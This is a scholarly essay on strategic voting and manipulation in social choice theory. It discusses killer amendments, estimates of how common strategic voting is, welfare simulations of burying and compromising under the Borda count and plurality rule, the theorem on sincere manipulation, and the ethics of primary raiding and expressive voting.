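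One approach is to rely on the last vote in a series, because a member has no later vote to affect by misstating her preference. In the Powell case, we can learn from the last vote who preferred the amended bill to no bill, but not who would have supported the original. Even a last vote may reflect what a member wanted her constituents to see, and so may a speech. A member who secretly opposed school aid could praise it in public if he knew the amendment would give him an excuse to vote no.

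Earlier votes are harder to interpret. On the same day in July 1956, the House voted 262 to 158 against replacing the bill with the Eisenhower administration's programme, according to Voteview. Only 194 members voted to pass the bill, so at least 68 of the 262 who had voted to keep it did not vote to pass it. Some of them may have disliked both plans, and others may have wanted to keep the version they thought more likely to fail.

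Researchers also use statistical models that place each member on a map according to her voting record and predict that she will vote for whichever option is closer to her. NOMINATE, the best-known method, assumes that members vote sincerely. Finocchiaro and Jenkins therefore look for votes that the model predicts poorly. If some members voted strategically on an amendment, the model should make more errors there than on the final vote. Extra errors suggest strategic voting but don't prove it, since a member might also depart from her usual pattern for a local reason unrelated to strategy.

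A study of House votes from 1953 to 2004 used these methods and case studies and found five amendments that looked like true killers, four of them new to the literature. This supports Mackie's view that successful manipulation of this kind is rare. It doesn't quite settle the matter, because the study covered only bills that the House amended and then defeated. It would have missed a bill that its sponsors withdrew because they saw a killer amendment coming.

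Researchers must also decide which options to ask about. The House had more than the three apparent options in the school-aid dispute, since it also rejected a different formula for sharing out the money that same day. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, points out that whenever a group sets a tax rate or divides a budget, it has infinitely many options, so no survey can ask about every pair. Researchers therefore have to assume something about the shape of people's preferences, and that assumption can determine the answer before they collect any evidence.

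If members have single-peaked preferences over one tax rate, a Condorcet winner always exists, at the median member's favourite. If they instead divide a budget among three departments, and each prefers a compromise between two divisions to whichever of the two she likes less, a Condorcet winner almost never exists, and where one does, a tiny change in preferences is enough to remove it. Ingham thinks Mackie overlooks this when he argues that cycles are rare. Mackie cites experiments in which committees reached stable decisions, but a committee can settle on one option even when its majority preferences form a cycle and a majority would prefer another option.

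### How many voters vote strategically

Public elections with secret ballots have no roll calls to study, but they have far more voters. Estimates of how many of them vote strategically vary widely, partly because some researchers have measured the share of voters willing to abandon their favourite if the situation calls for it, while others have measured the share who actually do. A voter whose favourite is one of the two front runners may be willing to vote strategically but has no reason to. In the hundred-voter election, all hundred might have been willing, but only the 25 supporters of C cast a ballot that departed from their preferences.

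Surveys usually measure the second group. A researcher asks people which candidate or party they like best and whom they voted for, and counts the mismatches. The method misses some strategic votes if people adjust their stated favourite to fit the vote they cast. It also provides little evidence of how people whose favourite was in contention would have behaved if it hadn't been.

*Inferring Strategic Voting* (2013), by the economists Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe, estimates how many voters in a Japanese general election were strategic, meaning willing to abandon their favourite candidate, and how many of those did so. It applies a mathematical model of how voters choose to municipal voting results. In the model, sincere voters respond only to the candidates, whereas strategic voters also respond to who has a chance of winning in their district. If similar places vote differently because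 different candidates are in contention there, strategic voting is a likely explanation. The paper estimates that between 63 and 85 per cent of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of these abandoned their favourite. The result depends on the model being roughly right about how voters form expectations, but the gap between the two shares is very large.

Dowding guesses that at most 5 to 10 per cent of voters vote tactically. This guess is about votes for someone other than the voter's favourite, so it is best compared with Kawai and Watanabe's lower figures.

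The share of voters who abandoned their favourite matters most when judging a particular result, because it limits how far strategic voting can have changed the totals. Under plurality rule, an insincere ballot can at most add one vote to the winner and take one away from a rival. If 4 per cent of voters abandoned their favourite, strategic voting cannot have increased the winner's lead over anyone by more than eight percentage points, so a candidate who won by ten points would also have won under sincere voting. If 10 per cent did, she would need a lead of more than twenty points for us to draw the same conclusion.

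This test can show that strategic voting didn't change a result, but it can't show that it did. In the hundred-voter election, 25 per cent of the voters abandoned their favourite and B won by ten points, so the test can't rule out that sincere voting would have elected someone else, and in fact it would have elected A. A national average may also be misleading for a single district, since voters have more reason to switch where their favourite is trailing and the race between the other candidates is close. Still, many elections are not close, and for those we can often say that strategic voting didn't change who won. Riker's claim that we can never tell a manipulated result from any other is therefore false.

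### Riker's own defence of elections

Riker thought elections were justified even if all they did was let voters remove officials, which gives officials a reason to behave. He called this the liberal view of democracy and contrasted it with populism.

Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn, in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986), were among the first to question whether this view is consistent with Riker's own argument. If manipulation makes results meaningless, a vote to remove an official seems as meaningless as any other. Mackie similarly argues in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, another chapter of his book, that Riker's liberalism amounts to removing officials at random, which gives them no reason to do anything in particular.

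Dowding defends Riker, arguing that when Riker calls a result arbitrary, he means that it need not match the voters' sincere preferences, not that it is random. An election may remove a good official and keep a bad one, but officials still have an incentive to behave well as long as bad ones are more likely to lose.

This seems right, but it weakens Riker's position more than Dowding allows. If bad officials are more likely to lose, then results carry some information about what voters think of them, despite strategic voting and agenda control. Riker can't use this information to defend elections and also say that manipulation makes their results meaningless. He could say that results are too crude to show which policies people want, but good enough to show when they are fed up. That position is reasonable, but it would need evidence about how much particular elections reveal. The fact that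 people can manipulate every voting rule isn't enough to establish it.

Dowding thinks Riker was right that votes don't reveal what the public truly wants, but he sees the same limit in markets. Someone who buys a pint of beer instead of a bottle of champagne shows only that she prefers the beer given the prices and her budget.

### Whether a strict proceduralist needs to know sincere preferences

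The strict proceduralist can ignore Riker's worry about undetected strategic voting. For her the collective will is f(v), so she needs to know that the ballots are genuine and the count is correct, but not what the voters really preferred.

Ingham gives this position a firmer basis. He defines a procedure by the choices it offers people and how it turns those choices into a decision. In an assembly of all citizens, a majority can pass or block any law by acting together, whatever its members' preferences are. He compares the assembly to a taxi driver, who controls where the taxi goes even if his preferences run in a circle and he ends up driving round the block. Ingham finds a similar view in Thomas Hobbes, who held that the will of the people in a democracy was whatever the popular assembly declared, and that a crowd outside the assembly had no will.

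The passenger, by contrast, controls the destination only if the driver would take him wherever he wanted to go, so we can't tell whether he is in control without considering what he wants. Ingham thinks that citizens who merely elect representatives are like the passenger. He imagines a country in which anyone may stand for office, but only members of a privileged class do, and they all agree on policies that everyone else rejects. Voters can remove any official, but can only replace her with someone who supports the same policies. Everyone follows the procedure, yet these voters have no control over policy. The strict proceduralist can say that they chose their representatives, but that doesn't entitle her to say that they chose the policies.

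A strict proceduralist also has to be careful about the Powell amendment. The House rejected the amended bill, and the 224 votes against it establish that, whatever the Southern Democrats privately thought. It doesn't follow that the House rejected federal aid to schools, because it never voted on the original bill. The New York Review of Books published a complaint that a minority had repeatedly used the machinery of Congress to defeat school aid. Anyone assessing that complaint has to find out what the majority wanted, and a strict proceduralist has no special way of doing so.

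On the fair-conduct reading, investigators need to know only how people behaved to say that someone broke a norm. They could establish that C's supporters had invented their poll without asking any of the hundred voters how they ranked the candidates. To show that the poll changed the result, they would need to know how many of B's 30 supporters switched because of it. If 21 or more did, the poll gave C the election. If only 20 did, C would still have won if one more had switched for some other reason, and the investigators would have to find out which voters believed the poll.

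## Judging whether strategic voting brought the result closer to what voters want

When strategic voting changes who wins, the new winner may be the better one. In the hundred-voter election, strategic voting elected the Condorcet winner. Some defenders of strategic voting generalise from cases like this, saying that it usually brings results closer to what voters want, so it does no harm and gives us no reason to doubt a result. Whether they are right depends on how often it improves results, and on whether a better result is therefore more truly the group's own.

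### How burying can defeat a majority

Strategic voting can also defeat the option that most voters want. Suppose 100 voters use the Borda count to choose among three options, with two points for a first place and one for a second. Of the 100, 55 prefer B, then A, then C, and the other 45 prefer A, then B, then C. The points depend on which side buries its rival by ranking it below C.

| Who buries their rival | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
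|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 145 | 155 | 0 | B |
| The 45 supporters of A | 145 | 110 | 45 | A |
| Both sides | 90 | 110 | 100 | B |

If only A's supporters bury, A wins although 55 of the hundred voters prefer B. Eleven of A's 45 supporters would have been enough. If both sides bury, B wins, as it would have under sincere voting, but C, the candidate every voter likes least, comes within ten points of winning. Six more voters who sincerely ranked C first and A second would have elected C.

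Burying can also backfire on the voters who do it. Suppose the 45/30/25 election had used the Borda count. Sincere ballots would give B 130 points, A 90 and C 80. If all 45 of A's supporters bury B, B drops to 85 points and C, their least favorite, wins with 125.

A's supporters could never have made A win by burying B. A has first place on all their ballots and last place on everyone else's, so it cannot get more than 90 points. The other 210 points go to B and C, so one of them gets at least 105. B still wins if 24 or fewer of A's supporters bury it, and C wins if 26 or more do. A supporter of A who knew all this would not bury B, but one who had heard that A and B were nearly tied, with C far behind, might well try.

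*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) used computer simulations to estimate how often, under eight voting rules, no group of voters could gain by voting insincerely. The Borda count was among the four rules most vulnerable to strategic voting. The Hare method, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest votes and transfers its ballots to the voters' next choices, was the least vulnerable. The simulations estimated how often voters could manipulate the result, but not whether doing so would make it worse.

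### Counting how much voters care

A's win in the 55/45 example goes against a majority, but it may still be the better result if the majority cares much less about the outcome than the minority does. Suppose we can measure how good each result would be for each voter on a scale from 0 to 1. Economists call this measure utility. Each of B's supporters would get 1 from B, 0.9 from A and 0 from C, and each of A's supporters would get 1 from A, 0.1 from B and 0 from C. Total utility is then 94.5 if A wins and 59.5 if B wins, so by this standard A's supporters improved the result by burying B.

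These utilities also affect who is likely to bury. Each supporter of A gains 0.9 if A replaces B as the winner and loses only 0.1 if the plan goes wrong and C replaces B, so they have good reason to take the risk. Each supporter of B would gain only 0.1 if B won instead of A and would lose 0.9 if C won instead of A, so they have much less reason to bury A in return.

In *The Welfare Consequences of Strategic Voting in Two Commonly Used Parliamentary Agendas* (2007), the philosopher Aki Lehtinen calls the general mechanism counterbalancing. In a large group, some people have reason to vote strategically for an option and others against it. These votes partly cancel out, but an option with strong support tends to gain more of them than it loses. Strategic voting therefore lets people show how much they care, even when the ballot doesn't record this.

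Lehtinen tested this idea by simulating votes among 201 people with three options, X, Y and Z. X faced Y in a first majority vote, and the winner faced Z in a second. The computer gave each voter a random ranking, random utilities and an unreliable estimate of how many others preferred X to Z and Y to Z. In the first vote, she chose whichever of X and Y offered her better prospects, given its chances against Z. Lehtinen ran 10,000 such simulations for each set of assumptions and compared the average utility with the average under sincere voting.

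Strategic voting gave a higher average in almost every case, but how much higher depended on the assumptions. When all the second-choice utilities came from the same random distribution, the two averages were virtually the same. Strategic voting's advantage appeared when Lehtinen made X a well-liked second choice and Y a poorly liked one, and it grew as he increased this difference. Every average in this comparison lay between about 0.51 and 0.535. These differences are more meaningful than they look, because an option picked at random would average 0.5 and, with preferences this random, no option could do very much better.

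In one example with 29 voters, Y was the Condorcet winner, beating X by 16 votes to 13 and Z by 17 to 12. X had the highest total utility, 15.43 to Y's 13.88. One supporter of X voted strategically for Y, but four supporters of Y voted strategically for X, so X won the first vote by 16 to 13 and went on to beat Z.

### Results under other voting rules

Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, ran a similar test on the Borda count, again with 201 voters but with 2,000 votes for each set of assumptions. This time he measured how often the option with the highest total utility won. He varied how much a voter had to expect to gain before voting strategically. At the setting he found most plausible, about 10 to 12 per cent of voters did so, and the highest-utility option won more often than under sincere voting. When he removed the threshold, 60 to 62 per cent voted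 strategically. Strategic voting still helped if some options were clearly better liked as second choices than others, but did harm otherwise.

He also separated burying from compromising, which here means moving a second choice to the top. Compromising improved the results whatever the pattern of second-choice utilities, but burying improved them only when some second choices were much better liked than others. So the benefits of compromising can't be used to defend burying.

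*The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (Lehtinen, 2008) reports simulations with 2,001 voters in which strategic voting under plurality rule significantly increased how often the option with the highest total utility won. However, some voters wrongly thought their favourite had no chance and switched to an option they barely preferred to the worst one. Plurality rule did very well only when Lehtinen gave voters some idea of how much others cared and stopped them from switching to a second choice they hardly liked. Approval voting, where people vote for as many options as they wish and the one with the most votes wins, did well whether or not voters behaved strategically. Green-Armytage lists approval voting among the rules most vulnerable to strategic voting, so a rule's vulnerability is a poor guide to the quality of its results.

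### Why the simulations do not settle the matter

Lehtinen's simulations show that widespread strategic voting can improve results, but they are weaker evidence that it usually does so in real elections. He generated preferences at random partly because this produces many close votes, where strategic voting matters most. The clearest gains also depend on the assumption that some options are much better liked as second choices than others. He thinks this assumption is realistic, and it probably often is, but the simulations don't test it.

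The conclusion depends even more on the standard of success. Under the Borda count, strategic voting made the option with the highest total utility win more often, but made the Condorcet winner win less often. In the procedure with two majority votes, sincere voting always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, so strategic voting can only reduce how often this happens. Anyone who thinks the Condorcet winner is what the voters want could use the same simulations to argue that strategic voting does harm.

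Lehtinen replies that voters themselves act on how much they care, so it would be odd to ignore this when judging the result. But adding up utilities requires comparing one person's gains with another's, and nobody can measure these exactly. In one of his own examples, one voter gets a utility of 2 from X and 0.5 from Y, while two others get 0.5 from Y and nothing from X. X has the higher total, 2 against 1.5, yet many people would choose Y. Lehtinen therefore limits how far one voter's scale can exceed another's, on the principle that each person should count roughly equally. He tried several scales within such limits, and strategic voting remained beneficial on all of them.

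This is a reasonable answer, but it makes total utility partly a matter of what we think is fair. It also doesn't tell us whether strategic voting improved the result of any particular election. To judge that, we would need to know how strongly the voters felt, which is even harder to find out than how they ranked the options.

Other researchers, several of whom Laiho reviews, have reached different conclusions. Ianovski and colleagues studied fifteen rules in 2022 and found that manipulation by a single voter generally made results worse. But they measured welfare by Borda scores, which count only how high voters rank an option and so leave out the information about strength of feeling that, on Lehtinen's account, strategic voting adds. With only one manipulator, strategic votes on different sides also could not cancel out. In 2012, Lu and colleagues used Borda scores to judge the Borda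 count itself. The sincere winner has the highest score by definition, so any change of winner through manipulation had to count as a loss. They did find that the expected loss was small, at most about 4 per cent.

Laiho also cites Eggers and Nowacki (2024), who found that strategic voting slightly improved results under plurality rule and slightly worsened them under instant-runoff voting (the Hare method). He finds no general agreement on whether strategic voting helps or harms welfare, or on how to measure its effects. On this evidence, the claim that manipulation is harmless because it often improves results is too general. It is more plausible for compromising under plurality rule than for burying under the Borda count.

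### The mechanism designer's standard

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to make rules for people who will act strategically. A mechanism designer judges a voting rule f by the results it gives when everyone votes strategically. She first decides which option should win for each possible set of preferences p, perhaps the Condorcet winner. She then works out the ballots s(p) that strategic voters with those preferences would cast, and checks whether the winner, f(s(p)), is the option she wanted. It doesn't matter to her whether any of the ballots are sincere.

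Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, gives a good reason to judge rules in a similar way. Social choice theorists often test a rule by asking what it would do with sincere ballots, but real voters may not cast them. He takes an example from the economist Nicolaus Tideman, with eleven voters and a runoff between the two options that have the most first places:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
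|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A has the fewest first places, so B and C go to the runoff, which B wins by seven votes to four. Now suppose the last voter comes to like B best. If she votes sincerely, A and C tie for the second place in the runoff. If A wins the tie, it beats B by six to five, so B loses because it gained a supporter. But a voter who foresaw this would still put C first, and B would win. A rule that looks defective with sincere ballots may therefore work well with strategic ones. Lehtinen gives other examples where the opposite happens.

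To use this standard, a designer has to predict how strategic voters will respond to one another. A common method is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of ballots in which no voter could do better by changing only her own. In a large election, this rules out few outcomes. If all hundred voters in the 45/30/25 election voted for C, no single voter could change the result, so this would be an equilibrium even though 75 of them prefer B to C.

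The designer gets a more useful prediction if she assumes that groups of voters can act together. Under plurality rule, a majority that prefers Y to the current winner X can elect Y by switching their votes to it. Apart from ties, only a Condorcet winner is safe from such a switch. In the 45/30/25 election, the Condorcet winner is B, the option that C's supporters helped elect. If there is a majority cycle, no winner is safe, because some majority would always gain by switching.

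This gives the defence of strategic voting a firmer basis, but it assumes that voters know the rule and roughly what others want, expect enough like-minded people to switch with them, and agree on where to switch. Laiho cites an experiment in which people often failed to manipulate even in very simple situations, so a designer who assumes that everyone will manipulate may make wrong predictions.

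Better information doesn't always raise total utility, either. In his simulation of two majority votes, Lehtinen found that fully informed strategic voters produced lower total utility than partly informed ones. With full information, the Condorcet winner won whenever there was one, however little its supporters cared. With some uncertainty, voters considered how much they stood to gain or lose, so strength of feeling had more influence on the result. Very bad information can still lower total utility. In another of Lehtinen's examples, a voter deserts her favourite, the option with the highest total utility, in the first vote because she wrongly believes it would lose the second.

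### What a majority can protect itself against

If we judge a result by what majorities prefer, it matters whether a majority can defend itself against other people's strategic votes. MacIntyre (2002) examines representative cases of supposedly "dishonest" voting in *|N| Cheers For Democracy* and argues that misrepresenting one's preferences "need never harm any majority". He says majorities may even benefit, including when there is no majority cycle, and concludes that democracy requires strategy.

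Under the Borda count, strategic voting can harm a majority. If the 45 supporters of A bury B by ranking it last, and the 55 supporters of B vote sincerely, B loses. B would have won if at least 36 of the 55 had buried A in return. More generally, when there are three options, a majority with a shared favourite can always elect it under the Borda count if its members know how everyone else will vote. They rank it first and divide their second places between the two rivals so that neither catches up.

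Dowding and van Hees report two findings by the political scientist Nicholas Miller. When a group votes proposals up or down one at a time and everyone votes strategically, the result can be better for some members and worse for none. When the group pairs proposals against each other and everyone votes strategically, the possible outcomes narrow in a way that a majority prefers. These findings support MacIntyre's more hopeful claim, but they concern groups where everyone votes strategically. In the 55/45 example, A wins because only one side votes strategically.

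So the majority can protect itself only if it knows that it needs to. Anyone who argues that the manipulation did no harm because the 55 could have responded should also ask whether they knew about it. If A's supporters kept their plan quiet until the count, the majority's power to stop them was of little use.

### Whether a better result is more the group's own

Even if we could establish that strategic voting had improved a result, the improvement would not be a reason to count the result as the collective will under any of the three readings of the procedural view. Under the ballots-as-cast reading, A's win by burying and B's win in the plurality election both count, although only one of them went against a majority. Under the actual-preferences reading, neither counts. Under the fair-conduct reading, whether a result counts depends on whether the voters kept to the group's norms, and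 breaking those norms can still improve the result.

Even if a group's will depends partly on what its members want, a result that gives them more of it need not be closer to that will. Identifying the group's will with the best option gives up the procedural view, as the actual-preferences reading does. It also makes voting oddly dispensable. Suppose everyone in the 45/30/25 election votes sincerely under plurality rule and A wins, but the clerk announces B as the winner because a perfectly accurate survey shows that B would beat A and C. The voters haven't chosen B, even if most of them are delighted with the result.

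When the supporters of C vote for B, on the other hand, 55 people use their own votes to get a result they all prefer to A. B is just as good a result when the clerk announces it, but here it seems to be the voters' own because they brought it about.

Lehtinen gives an example in which strategic voting raises total utility but defeats the option most voters like best. Two voters get a utility of 1 from Y, 0.9 from X and 0 from Z. A third gets 1 from X, 0.9 from Z and 0 from Y. They vote first between X and Y, then between the winner and Z. If everyone voted sincerely, Y would win both votes by two to one. But the two who like Y best are afraid it might lose to Z and think X is a safer choice, so they vote for X. X wins, and total utility is 2.8 instead of 2.

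The two voters who switched are both slightly worse off. As a majority, they could have elected their favourite, but they gave that up because of a groundless fear. A utilitarian and the third voter both have good reason to welcome the result. But if X is the choice of these three people, that is because they voted for it, and it is hard to see why the extra 0.8 would make it more truly their choice.

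The quality of results matters more when a group is choosing its voting rule. Members might adopt plurality rule knowing that voters will abandon candidates who have no chance, and expecting this to produce better winners. They would then have allowed for strategic voting when they agreed to the rule, which is a reason to accept the results as their own. But that reason applies equally when strategic voting makes the result worse.

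## Judging whether a strategic ballot is dishonest

A group may expect strategic votes, accept the winners they produce, and still think that the people who cast them are lying. Dowding and van Hees call this worry the sincerity argument against manipulation. One can set it out in four steps:

1. A ballot is a statement of what the voter prefers.
2. A strategic voter knows that her ballot misstates what she prefers.
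3. So she is lying.
4. A result built on lies is not the group's will.

Borda seems to have had something like this in mind when he said that his scheme was for honest men, as does José Isidoro Morales, who recommended the Borda count in 1797. *Ethics of Strategic Voting in Popular Elections* (Łyżwa, 2022) quotes Morales as saying that the censure of other electors would protect merit and justice if the vote was public, and "pangs of conscience" would do so if it was secret. An elector would feel such pangs only if she thought she was doing wrong.

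Someone who holds the ballots-as-cast reading can reject the last step, because on that reading a dishonest ballot counts like any other. On the fair-conduct reading, a lie matters if it breaks a norm the group has accepted, so we need to know whether strategic voters are lying.

Whether a strategic ballot is dishonest depends on what the voter has been asked to do. The prize jurors described earlier had each promised to name the entry she thought best, so a juror who names a different one misleads the others. In a public election under plurality rule, voters are usually told to choose one candidate, not to say which they like best. Everyone knows that some people vote for a second choice, so nobody is entitled to assume that a voter chose her favourite.

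The word "sincere" can hide this difference, because outside social choice theory "insincere" means dishonest. The Prindle Institute (2019), an ethics centre, objects that calling strategic votes "not sincere" casts doubt on their legitimacy before anyone has examined them. It compares the strategic voter to someone who chooses a diet after careful reflection and is surely eating the diet she prefers.

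### Voting for the best available option

Dowding and van Hees argue that many strategic votes are sincere even in the ordinary sense. Their main example is the Nader supporter who voted for Gore in 2000 because she knew Nader had no real chance and wanted Gore to beat Bush. They compare her to someone who would love to have the new Harry Potter book on its release day but stays home because she expects the shop to sell out. Nobody would call that person insincere for taking other people's choices into account. A voter who ignored what was feasible would be naive or stubborn, which is not the same as being sincere.

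The comparison works if a vote is a choice. The reader who stays at home hasn't told anyone what she wants. If a survey had asked her which book she most wanted, and she had named another because it was in stock, her answer would have been false. So the reply is best read as attacking the first step of the argument. A Nader supporter who votes for Gore is choosing between the results she can help bring about, and she would be lying only if the ballot had asked her to name her favourite.

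Dowding and van Hees don't claim that every strategic vote is like this. In their example of an insincere one, four voters choose among three options, x, y and z:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | y | z | x |
| j | x | y | z |
| k | z | x | y |
| l | z | y | x |

The rule selects x, which might be the status quo, unless another option has more first places than any of its rivals. If everyone votes sincerely, z wins with two first places. Voter j likes x most and z least. Suppose she instead names y as her favourite, though she doesn't want y to win. Then y and z tie with two first places each, so the rule selects x.

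In a similar example from Łyżwa, five board members choose among three budgets by plurality rule. One of them, also called j, again likes x best, then y, then z. If everyone voted sincerely, y and z would tie with two votes each. She votes for y instead, and y wins with three. In both examples a voter with the ranking x, y, z names y, but the board member does so because she wants y to win. Nobody could tell from the ballot alone which kind of vote it was.

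### The theorem about sincere manipulation

Dowding and van Hees use this difference to define sincere manipulation. Let R be a voter's true ranking, and let R^y be the same ranking with y moved to the top. Suppose that everyone outside some group of voters submits her true ranking. The group can manipulate sincerely if there is an option y for which three things are true:

- If every member of the group submits R^y, y wins.
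- Every member prefers y to the option that would win if they all submitted their true rankings.
- The group cannot, by any other change to its ballots, get a different result that is at least as good as y for every member.

The group may contain one voter or many, so the definition covers Nader's supporters acting together.

A voting rule is immune to insincere manipulation if every group that can gain by misreporting its preferences can also manipulate sincerely. The rule in the four-voter example is not immune, because voter j can gain by misreporting but cannot manipulate sincerely. Misreporting gets her x, which is already at the top of her true ranking, so she cannot move it higher.

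Immunity is equivalent to a simpler property called top-monotonicity. A rule is top-monotonic if the winner still wins after some voters change their ballots, as long as each of them now ranks it first, regardless of how they reorder the other options. This is weaker than the monotonicity used earlier to prove the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, because that condition also applies when voters leave the winner in second or third place.

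Plurality rule is top-monotonic, because a winner that moves to the top of more ballots gains votes while its rivals gain none. A rule that keeps the status quo unless another option is ranked first on two thirds of the ballots is also top-monotonic. The Borda count is not, as the earlier example with options P, Q, R and S shows. The third voter got Q elected by ranking it first and burying P in last place. If she moves P back up to second, Q is still first on her ballot, but P wins.

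Dowding and van Hees prove that a rule is immune to insincere manipulation if and only if it is top-monotonic.

First, suppose a group can gain by misreporting under a top-monotonic rule. Let y be the best result the group can get, meaning that no other result it can get is better for every member. The ballots that produce y may be misleading in any way. If each member replaces her ballot with R^y, all the changed ballots rank y first, so y still wins by top-monotonicity, and the group has manipulated sincerely.

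Second, if a rule is not top-monotonic, then some set of ballots elects y, but y loses after certain voters change their ballots to put it first. If they change one at a time, one voter's change is the first to make y lose. Suppose her new ballot is her true ranking and all the other ballots at that point are sincere. She likes y best, but y loses if she submits that ranking and wins if she submits her old ballot. She can gain by misreporting, but she can't manipulate sincerely, because y is already at the top of her ranking and she would not settle for anything else. So the rule is not immune.

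Voter j is in this position. When she names y, x wins, and when she puts x first, x loses to z.

Dowding and van Hees conclude that people who worry only about insincerity need not worry about the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Plurality rule can be manipulated, but anyone who can manipulate it can do so sincerely. They consider this a strong argument for plurality rule if only sincerity matters.

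### What immunity does not rule out

An "immune" rule can still count insincere ballots, since the definition requires only that a sincere alternative exists. In the hundred-voter election, sixteen of C's 25 supporters were enough to elect B. If the other nine had voted for a joke candidate none of them wanted, the group would still have elected B, and plurality rule would still be immune.

Plurality rule has a better defence than the theorem, at least in a single election with ties broken among the leaders. Suppose a voter switches from her sincere ballot and changes the result to one she prefers. The old winner wasn't her favourite, so he loses no votes when she switches. Only the candidate she now names gains a vote, so only that candidate can replace him. A lone voter therefore cannot do what j did and get one option by voting for another.

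Another difficulty concerns the ranking R^y, because Dowding and van Hees treat every ballot as a full ranking, even under plurality rule, where only first place counts. Suppose voters are asked to list the candidates in order of preference, and a Nader supporter writes Gore, Nader, Bush. She counts as manipulating sincerely if this elects Gore, because she wants Gore to win. But her ballot falsely states that she prefers Gore to Nader. "Sincere" in their sense describes what a voter is trying to achieve, so a sincere voter can still write something false. Sincerity of this kind is enough to defend a tactical vote under plurality rule, but not a false ranking given to people who have asked for a true one.

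### Raiding another party's primary

The theorem also applies to one vote at a time, but many elections have more than one stage. In American open primaries, voters can help choose the candidate of a party they don't support. Some raid the other party by voting for whichever of its candidates would be easiest to beat.

Suppose K and L are competing for one party's nomination, and M is unopposed for the other's. A hundred voters have these preferences:

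| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | M | K | L |
| 25 | L | K | M |
| 20 | K | L | M |
| 10 | K | M | L |

If M's supporters stay out of the primary, K beats L by 30 votes to 25 and then beats M in the general election by 55 to 45. But if six of M's supporters cross over and vote for L, the candidate they like least, L wins the nomination by 31 to 30. M then beats L in the general election by 55 to 45.

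Each stage was a vote between two options, and nobody can gain in a single vote of that kind by voting for the option she wants to lose. The raiders gained because the first vote decided the options in the second. They could not have gained by voting sincerely, since their favourite, M, was not standing in that primary. So a procedure can be open to insincere manipulation even though every vote in it, taken alone, is immune.

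Holbo (2016), in *The Ethics of Non-strategic Voting (That Looks Like Strategic Voting)*, quotes a case from a book by the political theorist Russell Muirhead. In 1992 Mitt Romney, then a registered independent with Republican sympathies, voted for Paul Tsongas in the Massachusetts Democratic primary. He explained that in such cases he would "vote for the person I thought would be the weakest opponent for the Republican". Twenty years later, Romney was seeking the Republican nomination. When his rival Rick Santorum paid for automated calls asking Michigan Democrats to vote in the Republican primary, Romney called it "a terrible dirty trick".

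Whether Romney's vote in 1992 was dishonest depends on what a primary ballot means. He wanted Tsongas to win the primary, so his ballot was accurate if it meant "this is the nominee I want", but misleading if it meant "this is the person I would like as president" or even "this is the best of the Democrats". Voters disagree about which it means. Muirhead reports, from a conversation with a poll worker, that many voters at one Texas polling place in 2008 asked for both parties' ballots because they wanted to choose both candidates in the general election. Holbo is sceptical of the story but points out that the request is not illogical.

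He also imagines Mary, a Hillary Clinton supporter who votes for John Kasich in the 2016 Republican primary even though Clinton would find him harder to beat than Donald Trump. Mary thinks Kasich would be a better president than Trump and that the country deserves a contest between the best candidates of each party. Her friend Ann objects that it is still wrong to interfere in another party's decision.

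Mary's vote is completely sincere, so Ann can't object that it is dishonest. Ann objects because she thinks the nomination belongs to Republicans. The same complaint applies to raiders, whatever their ballots mean. A party that opens its primary to everyone has weakened the complaint against Mary, since it has invited outsiders to take part. It can still object to raiders on the fair-conduct reading if its members and the voters generally understood the invitation as one to help choose a good candidate.

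### Votes as expressions of support

A strategic voter who deceives nobody may still give up the chance to express their values. On the expressive theory of voting, people vote to show their commitment to a party or a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) compares this to wearing a band's T-shirt at its concert. The theory is attractive because one vote so rarely decides anything. Ridge (2021), in *Voting for Less than the Best*, cites an estimate that the average American had about one chance in 60 million of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If so small a chance isn't a good enough reason to vote, expressing one's values might be. But then voting for someone you disapprove of seems pointless.

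In 1977 Paul Meehl argued that in a very large election, either you have no duty to vote, because your vote will almost certainly change nothing, or you ought to vote for whichever candidate you think best, however poor her chances. Ridge thinks the most promising answer to this dilemma starts from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that voters can be responsible for a result together even if no single vote decides it. On such a view, each supporter of C who votes for B can take some responsibility for keeping A out.

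Ridge also considers a Kantian argument against strategic voting, according to which voters could not all follow the rule "vote for your favourite unless she has no realistic chance". Each voter would have to know how the others were going to vote before she could decide, and they would have to know the same about her. But real voters can look at the last election or at a survey of people's favourites, neither of which depends on how anyone decides to vote this time.

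The image of cheering for a team you want to lose fits the raider and voter j better than it fits the supporter of C, who does want B to win once C is out of the running. Dowding and van Hees similarly say that a sincere manipulator's choice still expresses her will. But the supporter of C can't express her support for C.

Wodak (2019), in *The Expressive Case Against Plurality Rule*, thinks plurality rule has a serious fault. Suppose a voter regards A as a great evil and B as a lesser one, and can endorse only C in good conscience, but C has no chance of winning. She can make A less likely to win only by voting for B, and people will treat that vote as an endorsement of B. Some philosophers will say she faces a real moral dilemma, because she has a duty to prevent harm and another not to endorse evil. Others will say the dilemma is only apparent. Wodak thinks the rule is objectionable either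 way, because votes for B will mislead people about how much support B has.

In the hundred-voter election, B receives 55 votes, 25 of them from people who prefer C. If B claims that 55 voters support her programme, she is wrong. But sincere voting would not have been more informative. A would have won with 45 votes, and the ballots would not have shown that the other 55 voters ranked A last. A plurality ballot records only one name, so it leaves out most of what the voter thinks, whether or not the vote is strategic.

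Whether strategic votes give the winner a false mandate may depend on what a mandate is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, political scientists have looked for evidence that a bigger margin helps a winner get more done in office, and they now reject the idea. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has suggested that a mandate could instead concern what the winner is entitled to do. A narrow winner may be only a delegate, who should do what her constituents want, while a large margin may make her a trustee, who may do what she thinks best.

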